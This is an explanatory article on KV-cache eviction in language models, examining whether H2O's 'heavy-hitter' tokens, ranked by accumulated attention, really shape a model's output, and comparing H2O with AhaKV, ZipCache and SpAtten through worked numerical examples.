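# Heavy-hitter tokens in attention caches and what they show about which context tokens shape a model's output

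## What is the attention cache, and why are tokens dropped from it?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token through an operation called attention, which uses two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The attention cache, which engineers usually call the KV cache, stores these vectors in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. The cache grows with each token, and for a long document or many users at once, it can take up more memory than the model itself.

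One remedy is to discard part of the cache. In *H2O*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) proposed a policy called the "heavy-hitter oracle", which keeps the most recent tokens and a small number of older ones, the heavy hitters, that have received the most attention so far. They describe the heavy hitters as influential tokens, critical to what the model generates, so they are making a claim about which parts of a text shape a model's output as well as proposing a way to manage memory.

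### How an attention head works

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers as a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer adds something to the vector, and after the last layer the network converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information from one token to another; the rest of the layer processes each token separately. Dozens of attention heads carry out this step in parallel, each with its own matrices learned in training.

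A head multiplies the vector of each token by three matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. When the model processes the current token, the head takes that token's query and compares it with the key of every token up to and including the current one. The comparison is a dot product: the head multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides each product by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1:

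*a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

The share *a*ᵢ is the attention weight of token *i*. The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these shares:

*o* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *v*ᵢ

The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas as the standard form of the operation.

Suppose the text so far is "Maria lost her", with one token per word, and the head is processing "her". Suppose also that each key has four entries, so √*d* = 2, and that the dot products of the query with the keys of "Maria", "lost" and "her" are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing these by 2 gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 0), the output is (0.67, 0.24, 0.45, 0). "Her" has the smallest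 weight but contributes more to the output than "lost" does, because its value vector is longer.

The layer multiplies each head's output by one more matrix and adds the results. Its attention output is therefore an exact sum of the heads' contributions, as *PeekKV* (2026), a paper on cache compression, explains.

Each attention weight is specific to one head and one current token. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes K2-Horizon 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers of 64 heads each, or 4,096 heads in all. Each head gives "Maria" its own weight, and computes a new one each time the model processes another token. Saying that a token "receives a lot of attention" therefore requires some way of adding up or averaging these weights.

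### Why the model stores keys and values

In this kind of model, a token cannot attend to later tokens. The key and value of "Maria" therefore depend only on "Maria" and the tokens before it. Recomputing them at every step would give the same numbers, so the model computes them once and stores them. It doesn't store queries, because a head uses a token's query only while the model is processing that token.

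*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of systems that manage the cache, divides the handling of a request into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one or a few passes and stores a key and a value for each prompt token in each layer's cache. Every prompt token attends to all the prompt tokens before it, so the number of query-key comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length, but the GPU can make them in parallel. Decoding begins once the model has chosen the first token of its answer. The model then generates one token per step, each time reading all the stored keys and values and adding one new pair per layer.

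In older models, every head stores its own keys and values. Most open models now use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one stored key and one stored value per token. K2-Horizon 32B has 64 query heads per layer but only 8 key-value heads, so 8 query heads read from each stored pair. They still produce different attention weights because each has its own query. *PeekKV* points out that memory is freed only when all the query heads in a group drop the same token, so a token that is useful to just one of the eight heads has to stay.

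### How large the cache becomes

The cache of one token takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads per layer × entries per key × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, has 48 layers and no sharing between heads, and the keys of all the heads in a layer have 7,168 entries between them. At 2 bytes per number this makes 2 × 2 × 48 × 7,168 = 1,376,256 bytes, or about 1.4 MB, for each token. A server that handles 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens at once has 131,072 tokens to store, which comes to 180 GB. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with this figure. The parameters of the model itself take up about 60 GB at the same precision, and the larger of the two GPUs in their experiments had 80 GB of memory.

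Grouped-query attention has considerably reduced the cache size per token. The table applies the formula to five models, at 2 bytes per number. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the dimensions of the two Llama models, and *Minima-KV* (2026) gives those of Qwen3.6-27B. The last column shows the cache size for 131,072 tokens, whether they belong to one long request or many short ones.

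| Model | Layers with a growing cache | Key entries stored per layer | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 48 | 7,168 | 1.38 MB | 180 GB |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 5,120 | 0.82 MB | 107 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 1,024 | 0.33 MB | 43 GB |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 64 | 1,024 | 0.26 MB | 34 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 1,024 | 0.07 MB | 8.6 GB |

Over the same years, contexts have grown enough to use up much of the saving. IFM's model card, *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, lists a context window of 512K tokens. At that length (524,288 tokens), the cache for a single request reaches 137 GB, about twice the 70 GB the model's parameters take up. Without shared keys and values, it would be 1.1 TB. Li and colleagues put the memory of one GPU at 40 to 192 GB. They calculate that a hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens each, to a model with the size and design of Llama-3-70B,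 need close to a terabyte of memory.

The cache takes up memory, and it also slows decoding, because the GPU has to move the whole cache from its memory to its arithmetic units at every step. Li and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 32K tokens after a 128K-token prompt reads about 1.4 to 1.6 petabytes of keys and values. A GPU can read the model's parameters once for a whole batch of requests, but it has to read a separate cache for each request because, as Singh notes, every request has its own. A smaller cache therefore makes long answers faster and uses less memory.

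### Eviction and the other ways of saving memory

Singh writes the size of the cache as a product of factors, one for each family of methods. One factor is the number of bytes per stored number, which quantisation lowers by storing keys and values at reduced precision. Qwen3.6-27B needs 65,536 bytes per token at 16 bits per number and 32,768 at 8 bits. Every token stays in the cache, but its keys and values are less precise. Singh reports that quality falls faster below 4 bits for simple schemes, which limits the saving.

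Cache size also depends on the architecture, which the developer settles before training. Grouped-query attention reduces it, as does multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one short vector. DeepSeek-V2 uses the latter and stores 69,120 bytes per token. Other designs keep a full cache in only some layers. In Qwen3.6-27B, 48 of the 64 layers compress the context into a fixed-size state, from which the model can't look up individual earlier tokens. Only the other 16 layers add a key and a value for each token. Tan and colleagues compared eleven leading open models in September 2026 and found that nine combine different mechanisms in this way or a similar one. All eleven can still retrieve individual tokens in at least some layers, so the choice of which tokens to keep still matters.

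Eviction reduces the number of tokens in the cache. An eviction policy sets a budget, which may be a fixed number of tokens or a share of the context, and permanently removes the keys and values of the tokens that do not fit. With a budget of 20%, the 180 GB cache in the OPT example shrinks to 36 GB. A policy usually decides separately for each layer and each head (or each group of heads that share keys and values), so one head may lose a token that another keeps. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, stress that eviction works on existing models, whereas a new architecture requires retraining. Eviction can also be combined with quantisation, which reduces the size of each stored value rather than the number of tokens.

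Eviction cannot be undone. If a head drops the tokens of a phone number on page 2 and, on page 40, the user asks for that number, the head no longer has the keys and values needed to retrieve it. Some methods avoid this risk by keeping the entire cache and reading only part of it at each step, which, as Singh observes, saves time but not memory. Tokens must be evicted before the later text is known, and trying every possible choice is infeasible because there are more than 10²⁰⁰ ways to keep 205 out of 1,024 tokens. Every practical policy therefore gives each token a score that takes little computation and evicts the tokens with the lowest scores. Attention weights are an obvious basis for the score because the head already computes them. The heavy-hitter oracle adds up the weights that each token has received.

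### Attention weight and influence

An eviction policy should preserve the model's output. Zhang and colleagues aim for text generation with the limited cache to give results similar or comparable to those with the full cache. The relevant measure of a token is therefore its influence, which is how much removing it changes the model's output. Suppose the model gives "keys" a probability of 0.30 after "Maria lost her" and 0.29 when "Maria" is removed, with the probabilities of all other words nearly unchanged. Then "Maria" has little influence on the next word, however large its attention weights are. Kim and Park measure the damage from eviction in this way, comparing the model's next-token probabilities under the full and reduced caches. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and increases as they differ more. The result depends on how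 a token is removed, because deleting a word from the prompt is a different intervention from deleting its key and value after the model has processed the prompt.

An attention weight is a number that one head computes during a single run of the model, whereas a token's influence is the difference in output between two runs, one with the token and one without. The formula for *o* partly connects them, because a token with a weight near 0 adds almost nothing to that head's output at that step unless its value vector is very long. But the final output also depends on thousands of other heads, some of which may supply the same information from a different token, and on later layers that process what the head passes on. A token can also affect the output indirectly. If an early layer adds information about "Maria" to the representation of "her", a later head that attends only to "her" still receives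 some of it. Kim and Park argue on this basis that the important tokens are not always those with the largest immediate attention, though their own method still starts from attention weights and follows them over several steps.

The success of a policy such as H2O would be easy to explain if tokens with high attention weights also had a large influence on the model's output. If they do not, a model might perform well on a reduced cache for some other reason, and its most-attended tokens would be a poor guide to what shaped its answer.

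## How unevenly is attention spread over the context?

The case for eviction depends on the claims that each query gives most of its weight to a few tokens and that the same few tokens collect most of the weight over many queries. The first claim can be true without the second. Suppose every query in a head gives all its weight to the token just before it. Nearly every token then receives a weight of 1 from exactly one query, so an eviction policy has no basis for keeping one token over another.

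A head's attention weights form a matrix with one row per query and one column per token. The first claim is about the rows, each of which sums to 1. The second is about the columns, because a column's sum is that token's accumulated attention score. Chari and Van Durme (2025) write H2O's score this way in *Compactor*.

### Few tokens per query

Zhang and colleagues tested the first claim by running a pretrained OPT model on the validation set of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They counted an attention weight as zero if it was below 1% of the largest weight in its row, and found that over 95% of the weights were zero in almost all layers. They concluded that 5% of the cache is enough to decode the same token at each step, and that the cache might shrink up to 20-fold without loss of accuracy.

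The rule measures how many weights are small, not how much attention they hold in total. In a row of 1,000 tokens whose largest weight is 0.05, the threshold is 0.0005. If 950 weights are just under it, the row is 95% sparse, but those 950 tokens hold almost 47.5% of the attention. If the largest weight were 0.091, they could hold as much as 86%. Real rows may be far from these extremes, but the sparsity figure alone isn't enough to rule them out.

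A single very large weight also makes a row look sparser, because the threshold rises with it. Many heads give a large weight to the first token regardless of its meaning (an attention sink). If the first of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of 0.6 and the other 999 share the remaining 0.4 evenly, each of them gets about 0.0004, far below the threshold of 0.006. The row counts as 99.9% sparse, although 40% of its attention is spread evenly over those 999 tokens.

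Even if each step needs only 5% of the tokens in the cache, different steps may need different tokens. Twenty queries that each need a non-overlapping set of 50 tokens will together use all 1,000 tokens in a cache. A policy that permanently evicts all but 5% of the tokens therefore depends on the ones it keeps being enough for later steps.

### The same tokens over many queries

Zhang and colleagues report that accumulated attention scores follow a power law, with heavy hitters in every layer of OPT-1.3B. This means that a token's score falls as a fixed power of its rank, and the share held by the top tokens depends on that power. If the score is proportional to 1/rank, the top 5% of 1,000 tokens hold 60% of the total and the top 20% hold 79%. If it is proportional to 1/√rank, the shares are 21% and 43%.

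Some of this unevenness would arise even if every query divided its weight equally among the tokens it could see, because the first token can receive weight from every query and the last only from its own. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first 5% would collect 20% of the total weight, and the first 20% would collect 52%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that summing the weights favours older tokens.

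Their plots are also hard to interpret because the horizontal axis shows vocabulary words rather than positions in a text. If a word's score is the total over all its occurrences, a word that occurs 5,000 times has the attention from all 5,000 added together. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, so the plot could have this shape even if every occurrence of every word received the same amount of attention. An eviction policy has to choose between positions, so the distribution over positions is the relevant one.

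The same caution applies to the correlation with co-occurrence. Zhang and colleagues counted how often words occur together in the data and found that words with high counts also had high accumulated scores. From this they infer that heavy hitters arise naturally from the statistics of text. But common words co-occur with others more often because they are common, so frequency could produce both the high counts and the high scores. The correlation may explain which words collect a lot of attention across a corpus, but a count per word can't explain why a head gives more weight to one "the" in a prompt than to the forty others, or why a name that occurs once becomes a heavy hitter.

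Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) provide a better test in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* because they work with positions. They averaged the weights each token in a document received over all queries and heads, which ranks tokens in the same order as summing their accumulated scores across heads. They then removed the effect of position and compared the rankings of 67 open models on 850 documents, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Each model's ranking correlated with the average of the other models at 0.86. In their main version, which also accounts for the length of the value vectors, the correlation was 0.87, and it fell to 0.02 when the average came from a different document. Which tokens collect attention, summed over the whole model, therefore depends largely on the text.

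Word frequency is a weak explanation of this shared ranking. Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict the ranking from five groups of word properties: position, surface form (such as length and capitalisation), frequency, predictability from the preceding words, and grammatical role. Grammatical role was the best single predictor, and leaving out frequency made the predictions only slightly worse. Predictions from all five groups together had a correlation of only 0.52 with the shared ranking, compared with 0.88 for a typical model's ranking.

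They also followed one small model, Pythia-410M, through its training. Its agreement with four finished models stayed near zero until Pythia predicted text better than a bigram model, which uses little more than how often one token follows another. Agreement then rose to 0.84 by the end of training. This result comes from one training run and 60 short passages, but it suggests that the shared ranking depends on more than how often words appear next to each other.

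### How much attention the top tokens hold

A shared ranking shows which tokens receive the most attention but not how much they receive. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) measures the amount directly in models with 0.6 billion parameters, for the queries that predict the first three tokens of an answer. It sorts each query's attention weights from largest to smallest and adds them up in that order. On average, the top 10,000 positions receive most of the attention in contexts of 32K and 64K tokens, where they make up about 31% and 15% of the context. This supports the first claim at these lengths, but because the weights are sorted separately for each query, it doesn't show whether the top 10,000 tokens are the same each time.

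In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) grouped attention by the tokens that receive it. He recorded the attention weights of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, over 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. He defined sinks broadly, as the first 64 positions, all newlines and any other token that takes more than 5% of the attention in its window. These sinks received 60% of the attention. The table shows where the other 40% went. Its last column multiplies his shares by this 40%, so the values are approximate.

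| Destination | Share of attention outside sinks | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | – | 60% |
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% | 7% |
| Function words further back, such as "the" | 17.3% | 7% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, sentence starts, numbers and other special targets | 11.7% | 5% |

About four fifths of the attention thus falls on sinks or on the nearest 64 tokens. In this setting, a policy that keeps the most-attended tokens and a recent window would capture most of the attention without identifying any important content in the middle of the text. Sinks include every very heavy token by definition, so the remaining 40% necessarily looks flatter than it would if Oskin had excluded only the first token.

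*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measures the first token's share of attention separately. In a model without any remedy against sinks, the first token of a 160-token context receives about half of the attention, roughly 80 times what it would receive if attention were divided evenly.

Measurements of how unevenly attention is spread in short contexts do not apply to long ones. Suppose one token's scaled dot product with the query is 8 higher than every other token's, which makes its exponential 2,981 times as large. The softmax gives that token a weight of 0.59 in a context of 2,048 tokens, but only 0.08 at 32,768 tokens and 0.04 at 65,536, because more tokens share the total. A head can stay equally selective in a longer context only if the gap between its dot products grows.

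### Differences between layers, heads and texts

The share of attention that goes to sinks varies widely between layers. In Oskin's measurements, sinks took 84% of the attention in layer 2 but only 35–39% in layers 0 and 13. Depth made little difference to how the remaining attention was distributed. In every group of layers, 48–57% of it went to the current token and the 64 before it. Sink strength also varies with architecture. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which compares a pool of models called OlmPool, finds weaker sinks in the full-attention layers of models that restrict some other layers to a sliding window of recent tokens.

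Heads within a model differ too, and some give nearly all their attention to sinks. In Mistral-7B, a quarter of the heads put at least 90% of their attention on sinks for more than 22.6% of queries, while another quarter do so for less than 0.4%. As a result, 323 of the 1,024 heads account for half of all the attention outside sinks, compared with 512 if it were evenly divided.

Different heads nevertheless attend to many of the same tokens. *ProxyAttn* (2025) takes the 1,024 tokens with the highest attention in one head of a Llama model, an eighth of an 8K-token context, and adds up the attention that other heads give to those tokens. The total is very high in every layer except the first, where attention is spread much more evenly. Shared sinks probably account for part of this overlap. If two heads each give 60% of their attention to the same few sinks, they overlap heavily even if the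 rest of their attention goes to different tokens.

How many tokens a model can do without depends on the kind of text. Chari and Van Durme contrast a list of random identifiers, which has almost no redundancy, with a prompt containing several worked examples of the same task, where many more tokens can be evicted.

The spread of attention also depends on what the model is doing with the text. Maiorca and colleagues compared five models' attention weights when reading documents and when repeating them. For each task, they ranked all cached entries by the largest weight each received from any single query, adjusted for the length of the vectors. They then counted how many of the top eighth belonged to each head. The two sets of counts had an average correlation of only 0.28. A head that attends strongly to many tokens while the model reads may attend strongly to few while it repeats the text,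 or vice versa.

Even knowing exactly how concentrated attention is in every layer would not be enough to determine where eviction is safe. In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) removed the tokens with the lowest accumulated scores from one layer at a time, then compared the model's summaries with reference summaries by counting shared words. Eviction did the most damage in a few layers, which varied with the model and the dataset. The experiment measures each layer's sensitivity to eviction, which may depend on how the layer uses its attention as well as how evenly it spreads it.

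### Heads that retrieve from far back

Some heads can find a particular passage thousands of tokens earlier and copy from it. Wu and colleagues named them retrieval heads. *DySCO* (2026), a paper on decoding from long contexts, describes such a head as concentrating its attention on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to write. If the answer to a question is a phone number, the head attends to each digit in the prompt as the model reproduces it. Retrieval heads make up less than 5% of all heads.

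Many of the other 95% also attend to distant text. In Oskin's census, 490 of the 1,024 heads gave more of their non-sink attention to distant content words than to any other single category, though most of them spread it thinly. To find out which attention to distant text helps predict the next token, he tested a simple rule for each head: find the earlier occurrence of the current token that the head attends to, and predict whatever followed it. After "Mr", for instance, the rule would predict the surname that came after an earlier "Mr".

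Oskin selected the 16 heads for which the rule worked best on two of the novels and tested them on the other two, then swapped the pairs and repeated the test. Thirteen heads appeared in both selections, all in layers 15 to 22. The rule applied at only a tenth to a fifth of positions, but at those positions it improved the prediction more than any rule that didn't use attention. Oskin takes these heads to be the ones that Wu and colleagues found. When he hid an item in a long document and asked the model for it, attention to the distant tokens also peaked at layer 15.

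Retrieval heads may not be equally distinct in every model. *Cracks in the Foundation* reports very low retrieval scores for all the OlmPool models. It suggests that the models may be too weak for the test to identify such heads, or that another mechanism may govern how the models use long contexts at that stage of training.

Retrieval heads, where they exist, show how much the two claims can differ. Suppose a head attends to a phone number on only one of 10,000 queries and gives one of its digits a weight of 0.8, which adds 0.8 to that digit's accumulated score. A comma that receives a weight of 0.001 from every query ends up with a score of 10.

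## How does the heavy-hitter oracle choose which tokens to keep?

If H2O had room for only one of those two tokens, it would keep the comma and evict the digit. It always keeps the most recent tokens and ranks the rest only by their accumulated attention scores.

### The algorithm

H2O splits its budget evenly between heavy hitters and the most recent tokens. Zhang and colleagues set the budget as a share of the prompt's length and tested shares from 4% to 60%. At 20%, a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives each head 200 slots, 100 for heavy hitters and 100 for the most recent tokens. The number of slots stays the same however long the answer gets.

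The first eviction comes at the end of prefill, when each prompt token has an accumulated score in each head. From a 1,000-token prompt, each head keeps the last 100 tokens and the 100 highest-scoring of the other 900. If a prompt fits into the slots, the head keeps all of it.

During decoding, each head goes through the same steps for every new token:

1. The head compares the new token's query with the keys in its cache and with the new token's own key. The softmax covers only these tokens, so their weights sum to 1 and evicted tokens get nothing.
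2. It computes its output from these weights, and adds each weight to the score of the token that received it.
3. The new token enters the recent window, and the oldest token in the window leaves it.
4. Among the tokens outside the window, the head evicts the one with the lowest score. The new token's key and value take over the free slot.

Each head ranks tokens using only its own attention weights. Zhang and colleagues' published code has two versions of the eviction step. One deletes the evicted tokens' keys and values, while the other only masks those tokens in the attention matrix, which is enough to test accuracy but frees no memory.

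### A worked example

In this example, a head has two slots for heavy hitters and two for recent tokens. The table shows each query's attention weights on its own token and the tokens before it. A token's score is the total of its column so far.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query of token 1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| Query of token 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | | | |
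| Query of token 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | | |
| Query of token 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | |
| Scores after four queries | 2.20 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.35 | |
| Query of token 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Scores after five queries | 2.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

After four queries the cache is full. Tokens 3 and 4 are in the recent window, and tokens 1 and 2 fill the other two slots. When token 5 arrives, the window moves to tokens 4 and 5, so token 3 can now be evicted, as can tokens 1 and 2. Token 2 has the lowest score of these three, 0.75, so the head evicts it. Tokens 4 and 5 have even lower scores, but the head keeps them because they are in the window.

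Suppose token 6's query then gives an attention weight of 0.35 to token 1, 0.05 to token 3, 0.40 to token 4, and 0.10 each to tokens 5 and 6. Token 4 leaves the window with a score of 0.85, while token 3 has 1.00 and token 1 has 3.05. The head therefore evicts token 4, although the latest query gave it eight times as much weight as token 3. Token 3 has the higher total partly because it has received attention from one more query.

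### Why it is called an oracle

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers that an algorithm could not work out for itself. An ideal eviction policy would need one because it depends on how much attention each token will receive from text the model has not yet written. Zhang and colleagues therefore call such a policy impractical and instead score tokens by the attention they have received so far. They report that at a 20% budget this score did as well as one that included future attention.

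Ordinary computer caches have a similar ideal, Belady's algorithm, which evicts the item whose next use is furthest in the future. This minimises how often the computer has to fetch a missing item from slower memory. Zhang and colleagues note that it is not necessarily optimal for a KV cache. H2O cannot fetch an evicted token again, and a mistake at one step changes the text that all later steps depend on.

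### The mathematical guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how good the kept tokens are:

f(S) ≥ (1 − a)(1 − 1/e) · max f − b

Here S is the set of tokens kept in the cache, f assigns a value to any set of tokens, and max f is the highest value any set of the same size could have. The allowances a (between 0 and 1) and b (above 0) cover changes from step to step and errors in estimating f. If a is 0.1 and b is negligible, the kept set has at least about 57% of the best possible value, since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63.

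The proof relies on submodularity, or diminishing returns, which means that an item adds less to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. Suppose passage A of a document contains facts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and passage B contains facts 1, 2 and 5. Passage B adds three facts to an empty collection but only one to a collection that already has A.

A greedy method chooses the item that adds the most at each step. With room for two passages, it takes A first and then B or C, for a total of five facts, although B and C together contain all six. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if f is submodular and never falls when an item is added, the greedy method reaches at least 63% of the best value. The bound for H2O extends their result to a cache that changes over time.

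Zhang and colleagues assume that real attention satisfies the conditions. In the simple version of their algorithm, f is the sum of the scores in the set. A token always adds exactly its own score, whatever else is in the cache, so returns don't diminish, which the definition allows as a limiting case. For the formal version, they suggest taking the square root or the logarithm of the sum plus one. Returns then diminish because of the function they chose, not because of anything they measured in a model. The choice doesn't affect which token H2O evicts, because both functions rise with the sum.

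If f measured how useful a set of tokens is to the model, diminishing returns would be doubtful. The last digit of a four-digit code is more useful to a head that has kept the other three than to a head that has kept none of them, which violates submodularity.

The proof also requires f to be very stable. From one step to the next, the value of the kept set may fall, and the best possible value may rise, by at most a fraction a/(10n), where n is the length of the text. With a = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.001%. The sum of accumulated scores exceeds this limit under ordinary conditions. Each query adds 1.00 of weight, so after 1,000 queries the total grows by about 0.1% per step. If the best set's share of the attention stays steady, its value grows at about the same rate, which is a hundred times the limit.

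The policy that Zhang and colleagues tested also differs from the algorithm in the proof, which has no recent window and may evict the newest token, whereas H2O always keeps it. And since f is a function of attention scores, even a perfect guarantee about f would not establish how well the model's output is preserved. Zhang and colleagues present the theorem as a reason to hope that a greedy policy works, and the evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

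### The bias towards old tokens

Token 4 was dropped in the worked example partly because it came after token 3. Early tokens collect the most attention even when every query divides its weight equally. In a text of 100 tokens, token 1 would then score 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 = 5.19, token 50 would score 1/50 + … + 1/100 = 0.71, and token 100 would score 0.01.

With ten slots for heavy hitters and ten for recent tokens, H2O would permanently keep the first ten tokens of this text. Every token that leaves the recent window has a lower score than those ten, and each new query adds the same amount to every score. The policy would therefore keep only the beginning and end of the text, regardless of what was in the middle.

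*ZipCache* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the bias toward early tokens to two causes. Early tokens receive weights from more queries, and they tend to receive larger weights because the first queries divide their attention among fewer tokens. The last token always scores lower than the first, because its entire score is a single weight below 1, while the first token receives a weight of 1 from its own query alone.

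An ideal score based on future attention need not have this bias, because at any given moment all the tokens in the cache have the same number of queries still to come. The bias returns if a policy adds up each token's attention from the moment it leaves the window, because an early token leaves sooner and its total covers more queries. *KVpop* (2026), which describes a policy that predicts future attention, uses such totals and offers the option of dividing them by the number of queries.

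Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove in *AhaKV* that the bias is systematic under a simplifying assumption. They treat the entries of all queries and keys as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, which gives all the weights in one row the same expected value. Each token receives weights from the same queries as the token just after it, plus one from its own query. Its expected score is therefore higher by the expected value of that extra weight, so expected scores fall from each token to the next.

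The assumption removes any differences in relevance between tokens, so the proof describes a tendency that real differences can outweigh. In practice, those differences may not offset it enough. Gu and colleagues examined one head of a Llama-2 model on a text of 3,600 tokens and found that H2O evicted a disproportionate number of tokens beyond position 1,500. They report a similar pattern in Qwen2-7B. Some of the early tokens may be worth keeping, and a plot of kept positions can't distinguish these from tokens that H2O kept only because of their age.

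### Attempts to remove the bias

AhaKV's main remedy is to add up only the weights from the last few queries of the prompt, so that the scores of all tokens before those queries have the same number of terms. The table compares this method with H2O's sum and a plain average for the example of evenly spread attention.

| | Queries that can attend to it | Sum of all weights | Average weight | Sum over the last 10 queries |
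|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 100 | 5.19 | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| Token 50 | 51 | 0.71 | 0.014 | 0.105 |
| Token 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Averaging removes the first cause of the bias but not the second, so token 1 still scores about five times as high as token 100. Summing over recent queries gives tokens 1 and 50 the same score. Token 100 still scores low, but a recent window would keep it anyway.

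AhaKV makes two other changes to the score. First, because attention tends to flatten as the text gets longer, AhaKV multiplies the dot products by a factor that grows with the number of tokens. This keeps the expected spread of the weights near that of an even split over as many tokens as the cache can hold. Second, AhaKV accounts for the value vectors, which H2O's score leaves out. It multiplies each score by the squared length of the token's value vector, after averaging that quantity over neighbouring tokens and dividing it by the largest one.

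AhaKV only partly corrects for age. During decoding, it goes back to adding each new query's weights to running totals. From then on, all prompt tokens gain the same number of terms, but tokens the model generates have fewer.

Gu and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and tested Llama-2-7B on five datasets. The average score was 50.6 for the full method, 49.3 without the restriction to recent queries, 49.8 without the adjusted softmax and 49.1 without the value vectors. Almost all the benefit of using only recent queries came from two datasets, and on one of the others the score was slightly higher without the restriction. Correcting the bias thus seems to help, but in this test it helped no more than adding the value vectors.

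A comparison between AhaKV and H2O suggests that a bias toward early text does most harm when the relevant passage may be anywhere in the context. With Llama-3-8B and a budget of 1,000 tokens, AhaKV scored 54.8 on finding a passage in a long context, the same as the full cache, while H2O scored 41.7. On summarisation, H2O scored 19.8 and AhaKV 18.7. However, the two policies also differ in other ways. Gu and colleagues reserved only 32 slots for recent tokens, so if H2O ran with the same setting, it did not have its usual even split between recent tokens and heavy hitters.

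The obvious correction is to divide each score by the number of queries that contributed to it. Zhang and colleagues report that this made performance worse, but they give no figures or reason. But He and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they gave Llama-3-8B a mathematics prompt that ended with the question to be answered, the accumulated score ranked the question's tokens low, while the average ranked them high.

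Differences between ZipCache and H2O may explain the disagreement. ZipCache keeps every token but stores low-ranked ones at lower precision. It also ranks every token, including the latest, so a bias against late tokens directly affects the question at the end of the prompt. H2O keeps a window of recent tokens, which protects the end of the prompt for a while, and uses the score only to choose among older tokens.

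Among those older tokens, averaging can create a bias in the other direction. Tokens often receive much of their attention from the queries just after them. Suppose a token gets a weight of 0.10 from each of its first ten queries, then leaves the window and gets nothing more. Its average when it leaves is 0.10. A heavy hitter that has received 0.02 from each of 500 queries has an average of 0.02, so a policy based on averages would evict it first, even though it is still in use and the other token is not. This could be why averaging hurt H2O, though Zhang and colleagues did not test the explanation.

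*On the Efficacy of Eviction Policy for Key-Value Constrained Generative Language Model* (2024) proposes RoCo, a policy that protects the tokens whose weights have varied most from query to query, instead of a window of recent tokens. Among the rest, it evicts the token with the lowest average weight. How well an average works may therefore depend on which tokens a policy protects.

### SpAtten, an earlier use of the same score

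Before H2O, Wang, Zhang and Han (2020) ranked tokens by accumulated attention in *SpAtten*. They designed a chip that uses this ranking to remove tokens while running BERT, which classifies text, or GPT-2, which generates it. They justify the score by claiming, as H2O later did, that a token with a large attention weight has more influence on the output. In later layers, the vector at a token's position also contains information from other tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that the weight still indicates the original token's importance, because each layer only adds to the vector and so preserves much of what was there.

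SpAtten gives each token a single score for the whole model, the sum of its attention weights over heads, layers and generation steps. When a token's score is too low, SpAtten removes the token from all later layers. This saves more work than H2O's eviction because later layers skip all processing of the token, not only the attention to it. On eight GPT-2 benchmarks, removing tokens reduced the data read from memory by a factor of 3.8.

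A single score for all heads can rank a token low even when one head attends to it strongly. Suppose a layer has twelve heads. One gives a digit of a phone number a weight of 0.80 and the others give it 0.001 each, for a total of 0.811. A comma that gets 0.10 from every head has a total of 1.20. SpAtten would remove the digit before the comma, and no head in later layers could use the digit. H2O would keep the digit for the head that attends to it and could drop it for the other eleven.

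Zhang and colleagues compared the two policies on three question-answering tasks with OPT-30B, and H2O scored between 1.1 and 2.0 points higher. They cite as one advantage that H2O chooses tokens separately for each head. But H2O also reserves half its budget for recent tokens, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from that.

### Why the scores are expensive to obtain

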